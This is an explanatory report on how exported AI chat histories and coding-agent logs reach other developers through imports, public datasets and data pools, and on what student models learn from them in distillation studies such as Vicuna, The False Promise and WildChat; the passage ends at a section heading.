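# Exported AI conversation histories as a channel for model distillation

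## What a chat export contains and how distillation uses it

ChatGPT, Claude and several other AI assistants let users download their past conversations as a file, usually called an export. The file contains both the user's messages and the model's replies. Developers have long used one model's replies to train another, so if a ChatGPT user uploads a year of chats to a rival company and the rival trains its next model on them, that model might gain some of the abilities that OpenAI paid to develop. Google already accepts such uploads. Google's *Import from other AI platforms to Gemini Apps* explains how to load a ChatGPT or Claude export into the Gemini assistant, and adds that Google uses imported chats to improve its services, "including training generative AI models". How much a competitor could copy this way, and whether the copy would keep the original's refusals and other safeguards,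 depend first on what the export contains and what a model can learn from it.

People want exports for ordinary reasons. Some want to keep their chats when they leave a university account, which OpenAI's *Exporting data from a ChatGPT Edu workspace* explains how to do. The programmer Simon Willison (2025), in *A new way to extract detailed transcripts from Claude Code*, wants to keep his transcripts because he considers them an invaluable record of the decisions behind his software. A user's ability to obtain personal data and move it to another service is called data portability, and some laws make it a right.

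### Learning from another model's text

A language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next in a text. Developers first train the model on a very large body of text, adjusting its weights (the internal numbers that determine its output) to make each actual next token slightly more probable. The resulting model continues text fluently but is a poor assistant, so developers fine-tune it by training it further on a smaller, chosen dataset, such as several thousand questions with good answers. Many then add reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks and is rewarded for good results, such as code that passes a test.

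Somebody has to write the good answers, and another model can do it. Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*, trace the idea to a 2015 paper by Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues, whose aim was compression: a small model that behaves like a large one and costs less to run. Hinton's student sees more than the teacher's answers. It sees the probabilities behind them. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the general form of the loss, the number that training tries to make small. Leaving out one refinement, it is

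`L = Σ D( q(· | x, y_<t) ‖ p_student(· | x, y_<t) )`

Here x is the prompt, y_<t is the part of the reply before position t, q is the teacher's probability for each possible next token, and p_student is the student's. D measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are, and the sum runs over all positions in the reply. The refinement, a "temperature", flattens both sets of probabilities so the student also learns how the teacher ranks unlikely tokens.

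A company with only a competitor's text cannot compute this. As *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (2026) explains, matching probabilities requires the teacher's full distribution at every step and a tokenizer (the scheme for cutting text into tokens) that both models share, and the strongest closed models usually offer neither. What remains is imitation: distillation by an outsider who sees only the teacher's text, not its weights or word probabilities. Researchers more often call it black-box distillation, the term that Chi, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, use. The loss now becomes much simpler. The student treats the token that the teacher actually wrote as if the teacher had given it probability 1, and the formula shrinks to

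`L = −Σ log p_student(y_t | x, y_<t)`

which is the loss of ordinary fine-tuning. Take a short exchange in which the user asks for the capital of Australia and the teacher replies "It is Canberra." Treat the reply as four tokens, counting the full stop, and suppose that the student, reading the same question, gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.8, 0.1 and 0.9. The negative natural logarithms are 0.69, 0.22, 2.30 and 0.11, and the loss is their sum, 3.32. More than two-thirds of it comes from "Canberra", the token the student found least likely, so the strongest correction falls there. If training raises that one probability from 0.1 to 0.7 and leaves the others alone, the loss drops to 1.38.

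*SODA* (2026) describes this kind of fine-tuning as computing the loss only on the tokens of the reply, with the user's prompt used purely as context. An export therefore supplies questions as context and answers for the student to reproduce.

Suppose the teacher's real probabilities for the third token were 0.90 for Canberra, 0.08 for Sydney and 0.02 for Melbourne. Hinton's student would learn that Sydney is four times as likely a mistake as Melbourne, while a student trained on text would learn only "Canberra". *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls the missing information "dark knowledge", the field's name for it. Anyone with access to the teacher can recover part of this information by asking the same question many times and counting the answers, but an export normally contains one answer to each question.

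Text also carries the teacher's phrasing and tone, which a developer may not want. *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* separates these from the teacher's decisions, such as which button to click on a web page, and points out that a student training on the text learns both at once. A small student then spends part of its training learning to sound like the teacher.

Even so, imitation can be simple. In a typical set-up, *Bounded Behavioral Indistinguishability for Black-Box LLM Distillation* (2026) fine-tunes its students on 4,000 pairs of prompts and replies and gives them nothing else from the teacher. Text also allows more complex training methods. Chi and colleagues train a second model, a discriminator, to tell the student's replies from the teacher's, and then use RL to reward the student for replies that the discriminator scores highly. With this method, a student of 14 billion parameters,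 Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, became comparable to its teacher, GPT-5-Chat, in an automatic evaluation of chat replies. Another language model did the scoring, so the result reflects how good the replies look in conversation and does not cover harder tasks. The method uses only text from the teacher, which exported replies can supply.

### What the files hold

According to OpenAI's *Exporting your ChatGPT history and data*, a ChatGPT export is a ZIP file that can take up to seven days to arrive. It contains the user's conversations in JSON, a plain-text format of labelled fields, along with other account data and a browser-based viewer with separate views for ChatGPT, files and OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. It does not include chats the user has already deleted. OpenAI offers these exports on its individual plans and in some university workspaces, but not to Business or Enterprise users, who have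 to go through the workspace's owner. The exported conversations therefore come mostly from consumers and students.

*Data Models*, part of the documentation for an independent program that converts these files, lists the fields. Every message has an author (system, user, assistant or tool), a time and a content type. The types include plain text, code that the model ran and its output, web pages that it retrieved, and "thoughts" from the reasoning models. Another field names the conversation's default model, which lets a recipient sort the replies by teacher model, though in some files the field contains only "auto" or is empty. When a user edits an earlier message, the file keeps both branches of the conversation. A companion page, *ChatGPT Export Format*, describes exports from early 2026 and also lists a file of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings linked to conversations, which a developer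 could use to filter the replies. It estimates that a heavy user's export contains 500 to 5,000 conversations and takes up between 100 megabytes and a gigabyte, much of which can be images and uploaded files. One heavy user's export could thus contain as many exchanges as the 4,000 in the experiment above.

Claude's export is similar in outline. Anthropic's *Export your Claude data* lists conversation data, account data and any voice recordings the user has shared, but excludes the original files the user uploaded. Individual users can export on every plan, and members of Team and Enterprise organisations can do so once an owner allows it. Portable AI Memory's *Anthropic / Claude*, written for a project to develop a common format for such files, checked its description against a real export of 90 conversations in February 2026. The export contained four files: conversations, projects, account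 details and "memories", the notes about the user that Claude carries from one chat to the next. The conversations contained blocks of text, thinking, tool calls and tool results. *claude_ai_export.rs*, part of the source code of pond, a program that reads these exports, handles the same kinds of block and also notes that the contents of attachments are absent. Portable AI Memory lists no field for the model's name, so a recipient may have to guess from the date which Claude model wrote each response.

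Coding agents leave a richer record, which users don't have to request because the agent writes it to their own disk. This record, called an agent log, covers a session in which a model uses tools, for example to edit and run code. Hugging Face's *Agent Traces* lists the folders where Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and a third agent, Pi, store their logs. The files are not encrypted. Anthropic warns that anything passing through a tool ends up in the log, including file contents, command output and any password that a command prints. *Codex CLI Session Lifecycle* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that Codex's logs include the model's raw responses, its tool calls and a note at each turn of which model was in use.

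The most detailed measurements come from Apache SkyWalking's *Claude Code Adapter*, the documentation of a monitoring tool whose developers examined about 3,000 log files (1.1 gigabytes) on one programmer's machine. The logs contained almost all prompts, replies, tool inputs and tool results. (The developer peteromallet, in *DataClaw*, a tool for publishing such logs, lists tool results as "not stored in session logs", but both Anthropic's documentation and these measurements contradict this.) Recent versions of Claude Code also recorded the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model. Tool results made up 38% of the bytes, technical bookkeeping another third, the model's tool inputs 6.8% and its prose 1.3%. Roughly 8% of the data could therefore serve as a target in the loss formula, with much of the rest as context. One programmer's habits may not be typical, but these proportions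 show why the size of a log is a poor guide to how much a student could learn from it.

Claude Code also keeps logs for only 30 days by default, according to Anthropic's *Data usage*. On the machine that SkyWalking's developers examined, 330 of 345 past sessions had no surviving transcript. A user who requests a chat export in December gets the whole year, but their coding sessions go back only to November unless somebody changed the setting or made copies.

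### What is missing

None of these files contains word probabilities, and neither *Data Models* nor Portable AI Memory lists a field for them, so a recipient of exports has to rely on imitating the model's responses. OpenAI and other companies once supplied these probabilities to developers who paid for access through an API, the interface that lets software call the model. Libon and colleagues report that many providers have since restricted them because they made models easier to copy.

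The larger gap is the reasoning trace, the step-by-step text a model produces before its final answer. Libon and colleagues call it an especially rich training signal because the student learns how to break a problem down as well as what to answer. Providers therefore restrict access to it. Anthropic's *Thinking*, part of its guide for developers, states that no setting returns Claude's raw chain of thought. Developers can get at most a summary written by a different model, and recent models by default return an empty field and an encrypted copy of the reasoning that only Anthropic's servers can decrypt. OpenAI also exposes only summaries for its o-series models, so the "thoughts" in a ChatGPT export are probably summaries too.

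How much readable reasoning an agent log contains depends on the provider's settings. SkyWalking's developers examined 2,604 Claude Code files with thinking blocks in one pass, and in 2,603 of them the blocks had no text. Older logs can contain more. The sample record in DataClaw has readable thinking from Claude Opus 4.6, the last Opus model for which Anthropic's API returns summaries by default. Codex logs pair a summary with encrypted reasoning, according to *codex session file schema*, and the summaries have become less detailed. In *Codex, I miss the reasoning summaries*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user gave the same coin-weighing puzzle to Codex and to the paid API in July 2026. The API returned paragraphs of summary, while Codex returned five headings, including "Analyzing second weighing outcomes for 12-coin puzzle".

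The recipient also doesn't choose the questions. In a query campaign, which is large-scale prompting of a model to collect training data, the collector picks prompts that bring out the abilities it wants and can ask again when an answer looks wrong. Libon and colleagues set separate budgets for distinct prompts and for calls to the teacher. In an export, the calls have already been made. If the assistant got a tax question wrong, the wrong answer is in the file, and unless someone filters it out, the loss formula trains the student to reproduce it. A year of chats may also mix replies from several generations of model, some of them weaker than the model the recipient already has.

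Libon and colleagues note that good prompts are expensive to produce at scale. An export supplies them free, together with the follow-up messages in which users complained, corrected the model or moved on. A recipient could benefit from these without distilling anything, by discarding the exported replies, putting the users' questions to its own model and training on the best of the results.

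## How exported conversations reach other AI developers

Exported conversations can reach other AI developers when users load the file into a competing assistant, publish it, sell it, or pool it with other people's files. Researchers and hobbyists also collect conversations that users have made public without using exports. Outsiders can count only what is public, so there are good figures for some published collections but almost none for transfers between assistants, which could easily involve more data.

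### Moving to a rival assistant

At the start of March 2026, Anthropic began letting new users import their history from other chatbots by copy and paste, as Bloomberg's *Anthropic Tries to Win Users From ChatGPT With Memory Feature* (2026) reported. The Decoder's *Google's new Gemini update makes it easy to import memories from ChatGPT* credits Anthropic with pioneering the method and links the timing to criticism of OpenAI over a military deal that Anthropic had turned down. At the time, some ChatGPT users were already looking for an alternative.

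Claude receives a summary of the user's history with another assistant. Anthropic's *Import and export your memory from Claude* supplies a prompt for the user to paste into the old assistant, asking it to list every memory it has stored about the user and anything else it has learned from past conversations. The user pastes the answer into Claude's settings, and Claude splits it into separate memory entries and may drop personal details unrelated to work. Anthropic offers this feature on all its plans but still calls it experimental.

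The pasted text is technically output from a competitor's model, but it is only one reply per person, mostly about their job, projects and preferences. The prompt also asks the old assistant to keep the user's own wording where possible. A student model trained on a million such lists would learn mostly about the users, and very little about subjects such as programming or tax law.

Google followed three weeks later. On 26 March, Sanglaji (2026) announced in *Make the switch* that Gemini would accept a pasted summary and also a ZIP file of the user's complete chat history, which is much more useful for distillation. Users upload the export in Gemini's settings, with a limit of 5 GB per file and five files a day. The old conversations then appear among their Gemini chats, where they can search them or continue a discussion that began in ChatGPT. Uploading a newer export adds any new conversations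 and overwrites the earlier copies of the rest.

Even a heavy user's ChatGPT export should fit easily within these limits. Google transfers only the text of the chats, not the images and files that the previous app generated. Their absence matters little for imitation, though some replies will refer to documents that weren't transferred.

Google saves imported chats in the user's activity record, together with any continuation of them. Its permission to train generative models covers both and has no exception for replies that ChatGPT or Claude wrote, so distillation is possible by this route. Google doesn't appear to have said whether it trains on those replies. It might avoid them to keep Gemini from picking up ChatGPT's phrasing or to stay out of a dispute over a competitor's terms, and it could use only the users' questions. Users can delete a single imported chat or everything from one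 upload, but deletion is unlikely to undo training that has already taken place.

Adults can use the tool with a personal Google account, but not with a work or school account or from the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway), Switzerland or the UK. Little seems to have changed since the launch. The help page included these exclusions and the training clause at the end of April 2026, and in late November Sanglaji's announcement still had its footnote excluding the same European users. Google's *ICYMI* (2026), a blog post from 19 November, again invited users to import ZIP files and AI-written summaries.

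*How to Divorce Your Chatbot* (Tech and Social Cohesion, 2026) reports that Meta now also accepts chat files from other services, and that whatever a user transfers falls under the new company's terms, including its rules on training. Anuma, a smaller service, extracts memories from ChatGPT, Claude and Grok exports and loads them into every model the user talks to (*Importing conversations*). OpenAI reserves a general right to train on what individuals put into ChatGPT and Codex unless they opt out (*How your data is used to improve model performance*). OpenAI didn't write this rule for imports, but it presumably covers a Claude transcript that somebody pastes into ChatGPT. Some of one model's text probably reaches another company's training data this way without anyone thinking of it as a transfer.

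Two nonprofit projects could change what recipients get. The Data Transfer Initiative's *AI & Data Portability* describes the group's common format for conversation exports, which covers messages, context and metadata. If providers adopted it, a recipient would no longer need a separate converter for each company's files. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a US digital-rights group, has released Selective Memory, a program that reads a ChatGPT or Claude export on the user's own computer and flags conversations about health, money, location and other sensitive matters. The user decides what to keep or redact. Redaction would probably remove little of an export's value for distillation, since most of the coding and homework questions would remain. For now, few people are likely to use the program because, as Tech and Social Cohesion points out, it requires Python and a review of conversations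 one at a time.

Neither Google nor Meta seems to have published how many people import their chats. But even 10,000 heavy users, with 500 to 5,000 conversations each, would bring in 5 to 50 million conversations.

### Publishing conversations

The best-known published collection is far smaller than that. It comes from ShareGPT, a website where people posted their ChatGPT conversations. According to the *Dataset Card for ShareGPT90K*, somebody, allegedly an anonymous user of the message board 4chan, scraped the conversations through the site's API before it shut down, and the files ended up on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and data. An early version held about 52,000 conversations and a later one about 90,000, with replies from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The exports of roughly 18 to 180 heavy users would contain as many conversations as the later version.

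The users had chosen to make their chats public, but other people, who remained anonymous, compiled them into the dataset. The compilers waived all rights in it, arguing that nobody can own the copyright in a model's output in the United States. They also argued that OpenAI's terms don't apply to people who download the data, because those people aren't using OpenAI's service. Whether they are right depends on contract law. The compilers openly noted that people might use the data to train competitors to ChatGPT. Developers did so, and the most famous result is the chatbot Vicuna.

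Newer projects mostly deal with agent logs, and several of them ask the user first. DataClaw, from February 2026, began as a protest. peteromallet calls it a "performance art project" and accuses Anthropic of building its models on freely shared information and then adopting policies to stop others from doing the same: "DataClaw lets you throw the ladder back down." (It handles OpenAI's Codex logs as well, though the complaint is about Anthropic.)

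A user starts by pasting a block of instructions into a coding agent such as Claude Code. The agent installs DataClaw, lists the user's project folders and asks which ones to leave out. DataClaw then writes a file on the user's own machine, replacing usernames, removing email addresses and searching for passwords and keys. It won't upload anything until the user, or the agent on the user's behalf, states that someone has searched for sensitive names and manually reviewed a sample of sessions. The published file includes the user's messages, the replies, the tool calls and any readable thinking from Claude, unless the user switches the thinking off. The datasets all carry the same tag, so a developer can find them on Hugging Face and combine them with a few lines of code.

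Hugging Face made this easier still on 7 April 2026. *Agent Traces on the Hub* (2026) announces a feature that lets people upload agent logs exactly as they find them on disk. The site recognises the format and displays each session step by step. The company lists "building training data from real coding sessions" among the uses. It doesn't require users to clean the logs first, but it advises anyone unsure what their logs contain to keep the uploads private. Users can also sync the log folder to online storage so that new sessions are added to the old ones, which gets around Claude Code's 30-day limit.

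Trace Commons is more careful about what it accepts. Its *An open commons for code agent traces* explains that a developer who has just finished a session on open-source work types a command, and the program checks that the repository (the project's shared folder of code) is public. The program removes file paths, usernames and secrets locally, shows the developer what it removed and waits for confirmation. A maintainer then reviews the donation before it becomes public. The organisers don't want private or client code. They object that coding sessions currently train the models of a few companies, and they want a dataset that anyone can use for training, so those companies could use it too. The number of donated traces is unclear, and no total is available for DataClaw either.

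*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), a research collection from Stanford, relies on a weaker form of consent. Developers install a logging tool called Entire, which records their agent sessions on a separate branch of the repository and links each session to the code it produced. If the repository is public, the branch is too, and the researchers run a program that continually finds and collects these branches. A developer who turned on public logging agreed to let people read the sessions, which is not quite the same as agreeing to join a dataset. The researchers take only repositories whose licences allow redistribution, and they remove credentials and personal details before release.

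By September 2026, SWE-chat held almost 18,000 sessions from more than 700 repositories, with 229,000 user prompts and 2 million tool calls. About 69% of the data came from Claude Code, and more than 6,600 sessions included reasoning traces. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used an earlier version, with logs up to April, that had only 5,785 sessions from 198 repositories.

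Tang and colleagues also gathered logs whose owners had not opted into any collection. SpecStory is a tool that saves a developer's chats with a coding agent as text files in a folder inside the project. When developers upload the project to GitHub, the chats can go with it. The researchers searched GitHub for that folder name and on 30 April 2026 downloaded every export they could find, a total of 14,789 sessions from 1,441 repositories, going back to September 2024. Some of these developers surely meant to share their chats, but others may have forgotten about the folder, and researchers can't tell which from the files alone. The collection is less useful for distillation because SpecStory's exports don't record which model wrote the replies, and the early ones don't even name the agent.

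The largest collection required neither an export nor a logging tool. GitHub runs a service on which developers hand a task to a cloud agent, usually its own Copilot agent, and on public repositories it displays the log of every session to anyone who opens the right tab. Richards, Horikawa and colleagues (2026), in *AgentLogs*, started from a list of two million public repositories and downloaded the logs through an interface that GitHub has not documented. They cite GitHub's policies, which permit any method of obtaining publicly available data. The result covers 363,624 tasks in 40,565 repositories, split into 635,886 sessions. (In AgentLogs a session is one run of the agent, so a task is closer to what SWE-chat counts as a session. By that measure AgentLogs is about twenty times as large.)

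Each log contains the prompt, the agent's reasoning text, and every tool call with its result. Most sessions also record the underlying model. Claude models account for 56.4% of sessions, or about 359,000, and GPT models for 17.5%. AgentLogs is on Hugging Face under CC BY 4.0, which lets anyone reuse the data, even commercially, if they give credit. Richards and colleagues intended it for research on software engineering, but a company that wanted to train on Claude's work could download the same 63 gigabytes of logs. The developers had put their work on a public repository, and the researchers did not ask them for further consent.

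Research collections don't have to expose this much. Richards and colleagues mention TraceLab, whose makers removed the prompts, tool inputs and agent's output from 4,265 conversations from 43 developers before releasing them, leaving nothing for another model to imitate. They also mention that Microsoft researchers analysed 13.5 million Copilot conversations and published only aggregate figures. The study covered 37 times as many conversations as AgentLogs has tasks, and even the largest public collection is small compared with what a provider can see of its own users' work.

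### Selling and pooling

OpenAI's *What is ChatGPT* says that users own what ChatGPT writes for them and may reprint or sell it, subject to OpenAI's terms. There is little evidence, though, that people sell whole exports to AI developers.

The clearest attempt to pay for exported conversations is the ChatGPT Data Collective, a Vana Foundation project that SiliconANGLE covered in July 2025. Techzine's *ChatGPT Data Collective gives users control over their data* describes how it works. Members download their ChatGPT export and upload the ZIP file, which contains complete conversations, feedback on the replies and account details such as the subscription type. In return, they receive crypto tokens based on the amount and quality of their data. Token holders vote on who may use the pooled data and for what. Members can update or delete their data later, though the organisers could hardly recall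 a copy that a buyer had already used for training.

The collective advertised modest applications, such as journaling and analysing one's own memories. Neither outlet gives a membership figure or names an AI developer that has bought access, though the collective's structure would allow such a sale. Axios' *Verb lets you sell your data to AI labs for training* (2026) describes Vana as asking users to pool their data and decide together which companies can train on it. A rival of OpenAI would need a majority of token votes to buy access.

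Verb, which launched in August 2026, is a marketplace for phone data. Its tracker collects activity such as shopping and social media use, and users set a price and can refuse to sell to particular companies. Its chief executive expects AI labs to be the biggest buyers. Nothing in Axios' account suggests that Verb handles chat exports, and Axios notes that earlier schemes to pay consumers for their data have struggled. Axios also reports that in August Meta released a coding agent with a significant discount for users who let Meta train on their work. Meta gets these agent logs directly from its customers, without an export or a broker. The logs mostly record Meta's own agent, so they would help Meta copy a competitor only where a user's project already contained another model's output.

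Companies pay for workplace data. Gizmodo's *Failed Companies Are Selling Old Slack Chats and Email* describes SimpleClosure, a firm that helps defunct companies license their source code, documents, emails and Slack messages. Citing Forbes, Gizmodo reports nearly 100 deals in a year, worth between $10,000 and $100,000 per company. The emails and Slack messages are conversations between people, and the article doesn't mention sales of AI chats. Still, the prices suggest that developers will pay for records of real work, and agent logs are also records of real work.

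Briefly's *Your AI conversations are a new treasure trove for marketers* reports a much bigger number from a seller of marketing data, which claims access to more than 150 million real conversations from users who, it says, agreed to tracking. A critic quoted there says those users think they are getting a free VPN or browser widget. The figure is weak evidence about exports because it comes from the seller, the intended customers are marketers, and the software captures chats as people browse. If the claim is even roughly true, though, a developer who wants other models' replies in bulk might get them faster from a broker than by persuading users one by one.

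Across all these routes, the collections with the firmest numbers tend to have the weakest consent.

| Route | What moves | Known volume | Consent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini chat import | Text of complete chat histories | No published figure | User uploads the file under terms that allow training |
| Claude memory import | A pasted summary | No published figure | User pastes the text |
| ShareGPT dataset | ChatGPT conversations | About 90,000 conversations | Users posted the chats; a third party scraped them |
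| DataClaw | Claude Code and Codex logs | No published total | User chooses the projects and approves publication |
| Trace Commons | Agent logs from open-source work | No reliable total | User reviews and confirms each donation |
| SWE-chat | Agent logs linked to code | Almost 18,000 sessions | Developers turned on public logging; researchers collected the logs |
| SpecStory exports | Chats with coding agents | 14,789 sessions | Developers left the files in public repositories; researchers scraped them |
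| AgentLogs | Cloud agent logs | 363,624 tasks (635,886 sessions) | No opt-in; GitHub displays the logs publicly |
| ChatGPT Data Collective | ChatGPT export files | No published figure | User uploads the file for tokens and a vote |

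## What models have learned from ordinary users' conversations

In March 2023 the university research group LMSYS fine-tuned LLaMA-13B, a base model from Meta, on about 70,000 conversations that ChatGPT users had posted on ShareGPT. The fine-tuning took a day on eight processors and cost around $300. Meta had spent 135,000 processor-hours training LLaMA-13B. LMSYS named the resulting chatbot Vicuna and reported in the blog post introducing it, *Vicuna* (2023), that it had more than 90% of ChatGPT's quality.

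That figure came from GPT-4. The group had GPT-4 write 80 questions in eight categories, including role-play, estimation and coding, and put them to both chatbots. GPT-4 then read each pair of answers and marked each one out of ten for helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and detail. ChatGPT's marks totalled 693 and Vicuna's 638, or 92% as many. This doesn't mean Vicuna could do 92% of what ChatGPT could, since in a separate comparison by the same method, LLaMA without any fine-tuning earned 74% as many marks as Vicuna even though it often failed to follow instructions at all. LMSYS called the test "fun and non-scientific", and warned that GPT-4 can make things up and is not very good at judging code and maths.

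Members of the group later studied GPT-4's marking more carefully in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023). GPT-4 agreed with human experts in 85% of the comparisons where both picked a winner, slightly more often than the experts agreed with each other, so its marks do predict what people like. But when the researchers showed it two similar answers and then swapped their order, it gave a consistent verdict only 65% of the time, and in 14 of 20 trials with maths questions it accepted a wrong answer as correct. Vicuna's 92% is therefore best read as measuring how good its answers looked to a reader who didn't check them.

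### The False Promise study

In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, published two months after Vicuna, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested what such models had learned. Their main dataset, ShareGPT-Mix, contained about 50,000 English dialogues from ShareGPT, 27,000 ChatGPT answers from a research collection and 10,000 exchanges from public Discord channels. They fine-tuned models of 1.5, 7 and 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens.

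About 70 crowd workers then compared the student models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, without knowing which was which. They rated roughly 70% of the student models' answers as good as ChatGPT's or better. The researchers had left out coding questions because the workers couldn't reliably check them. Adding more training data soon stopped improving the ratings.

Results were much worse on benchmarks with right and wrong answers. Training on ShareGPT-Mix brought no improvement or a decline on MMLU (multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects), HumanEval (short programming tasks) and Natural Questions (factual questions about people, places and things in Wikipedia). On Natural Questions, the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA fell from 20% to 15%, while ChatGPT scored 31%. Adding more data didn't help, but using a larger base model steadily improved the results.

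Meanwhile, the students sounded more and more like ChatGPT. Where ChatGPT answered with a list, untuned LLaMA did so 13% of the time and the student with the most data 81% of the time. A second answer from ChatGPT matched the first in 83% of cases, so that student had almost nothing left to learn about when to use a list. The share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. In one example, the researchers asked how one reinforcement-learning algorithm, actor-critic, improves on another, REINFORCE. Like ChatGPT, the student gave an overview, a list of differences and a closing summary, but it claimed that REINFORCE, which has no critic, uses a separate one for each action.

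The loss formula for imitation helps explain why style transferred so much better than knowledge. Almost every ChatGPT reply is an example of ChatGPT's style, so training repeatedly moves the student toward that style, while a particular fact may appear in one reply or in none. Gudibande and colleagues point out that the students' imitation data was about a thousandth the size of their pre-training data, and they argue that fine-tuning mostly teaches a model to use knowledge it already has. Fine-tuning can even do harm by teaching the student to guess, because when a reply states a fact the student has never encountered, the student is still trained to state it confidently.

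Imitation worked better when the researchers aimed it at one task. They took ten question-and-answer pairs from the Natural Questions benchmark, had ChatGPT generate 6,000 more like them, and trained on those alone. The 13-billion-parameter student's score rose from 20% to 27%, closing nearly two-thirds of the gap to ChatGPT. Some of the gain may just be format, because the benchmark expects a few exact words and a model trained on ShareGPT has learned to write paragraphs. Still, collecting 6,000 examples takes only a very small query campaign, and training on them improved this skill more than training on a far larger set of ordinary chats.

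### Evidence that chats teach more than style

Other researchers got better results from ShareGPT. In *How Far Can Camels Go?*, Wang, Ivison and colleagues (2023) trained LLaMA-13B on ShareGPT alone. Its score rose from 14.5% to 27.0% on school maths problems, from 42.3% to 49.3% on MMLU, and from 28.6% to 34.1% on coding. Zheng and colleagues trained LLaMA-7B on different amounts of ShareGPT data and tested it on MMLU and on MT-bench, their own set of 80 two-part questions. GPT-4 marks the answers to MT-bench from 1 to 10.

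| Fine-tuning data for LLaMA-7B | Tokens | MMLU (%) | MT-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 35.2 | 2.74 |
| 3,000 selected conversations | 4.8 million | 37.3 | 5.95 |
| First exchange of each conversation | 184 million | 44.1 | 6.04 |
| Complete conversations | 370 million | 47.1 | 6.00 |

Training on 3,000 conversations produced nearly all of the improvement in chat quality, while the MMLU score kept rising with more data.

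This conflicts with the flat MMLU results of Gudibande and colleagues. The difference may be due to the amount of training, since Zheng and colleagues used more than twice as many tokens and trained on them three times instead of once. Training may also have improved the student models' use of knowledge they already had. If so, weaker models should gain the most, which is consistent with the results. ShareGPT added 12 points to LLaMA-7B's MMLU score and 5 to LLaMA-13B's, and in Wang and colleagues' tests it added fewer than 3 to the 65-billion-parameter version's.

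Even in Wang and colleagues' favourable results, the 13-billion-parameter student model closed only about a fifth of the gap with ChatGPT in maths, a quarter on MMLU and less than a tenth in coding. Its score on questions in 11 languages fell from 43.2 to 30.5, probably because ShareGPT is overwhelmingly English. LLaMA-65B got 50% of the maths problems right without any ChatGPT data. Wang and colleagues still disagreed with the more pessimistic view of imitation, and thought it could bring large improvements if the data covered a wide enough range of skills.

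Most of the students were fine-tuned from LLaMA models that got less than half of MMLU right. By early 2025, *Building Instruction-Tuning Datasets from Human-Written Instructions with Open-Weight Large Language Models* (Ma, Mizuki and colleagues, 2025) described freely downloadable models as comparable to GPT-4. A recipient of exports today would start from a base model that already has most of the knowledge LLaMA lacked, so the 2023 failures are a poor guide to how capable the finished model would be. Old replies are also less useful now, since the recipient's own model may write better ones. Gudibande and colleagues anticipated part of this when they wrote that a company with an equally good base model could easily copy a rival's persona and behaviour without paying people to write training examples.

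### Newer collections and stronger students

The largest public successor to ShareGPT is WildChat. For *WildChat*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) offered free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to anyone who agreed to let them publish the chats, and collected just over a million conversations in a year. The collection has since grown to about 4.8 million, according to *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026). Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on the first three months of chats. The resulting model, WildLlama, scored 6.35 on MT-bench, against 6.13 for Vicuna, 6.26 for Meta's chat version of Llama 2 and 7.94 for GPT-3.5. Training on raw user chats was thus enough to match a professionally tuned chatbot of the same size on this test, though MT-bench scores mostly reflect the qualities that Vicuna had picked up from 3,000 conversations.

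LMSYS published a million conversations from a website where people could try 25 different models. In *LMSYS-Chat-1M*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) trained one Llama 2 student on 45,000 conversations with OpenAI's and Anthropic's models and another on 39,000 conversations with open models that users had voted for. The first student scored higher on both MMLU (47.7% against 45.0%) and MT-bench (6.03 against 5.86). Better teachers probably account for some of the difference, but the first student also trained on nearly twice as many tokens.

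Ma and colleagues made the most direct comparison between real chats and synthetic data. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on the opening questions from LMSYS-Chat-1M, paired either with the original replies or with new ones from the much larger Llama-3.1-405B. They also trained it on synthetic datasets, in which models wrote both the questions and the answers.

| Training data for Llama-3.1-8B | MT-bench |
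|---|---|
| Real questions, original replies chosen at random | 4.10 |
| Real questions, best original replies | 4.15 |
| UltraChat (synthetic) | 5.13 |
| Magpie (synthetic, best version) | 6.40 |
| Real questions, new replies from Llama-3.1-405B | 6.82 |

Training on real questions produced a higher score than training on synthetic ones (6.20 versus 5.61), even with the same teacher and the same number of examples. But another student, OLMo-2-13B, did better with the synthetic Magpie questions. Training on the original replies produced by far the lowest score, and picking the best of them hardly helped.

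The original replies in LMSYS-Chat-1M were unusually weak, so this result does not show that exported replies are worthless. Vicuna-13B wrote the replies in about half of the conversations, and GPT-4 wrote them in fewer than 1%. A ChatGPT or Claude export from 2026 contains much better replies.

Feuer and Hegde (2025) came closer to testing a commercial teacher in *WILDCHAT-50M*. They gave WildChat's prompts to more than 50 open models and trained Llama-3.1-8B on the replies of several of them. For comparison, they also trained it on WildChat's original replies, about three-quarters of which came from GPT-3.5. The benefit of more data tapered off fairly quickly with the GPT replies, but the student's average score was still rising at 500,000 conversations with the newer models' replies.

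Their students copied style very closely. One trained on replies from Qwen-2.5-72B used headings, bold type and lists at 91% of its teacher's rate on average, and one trained on Llama-3.3-70B at 105%. Capability didn't transfer as reliably. Across six benchmarks, the better of these two teachers produced the better student only half the time, no better than chance. On the competition problems of the MATH benchmark, students of six different teachers all scored between 3% and 6%. Feuer and Hegde conclude that students readily inherit clarity, tone and comprehensiveness from general chats, but inherit knowledge and mathematics only from data curated for the purpose. The split between style and capability therefore persisted with a much stronger base model. Blending several teachers' replies didn't help either, so a recipient with exports from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini should probably expect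 the average of the three.

### What ordinary chats cover and what filtering can recover

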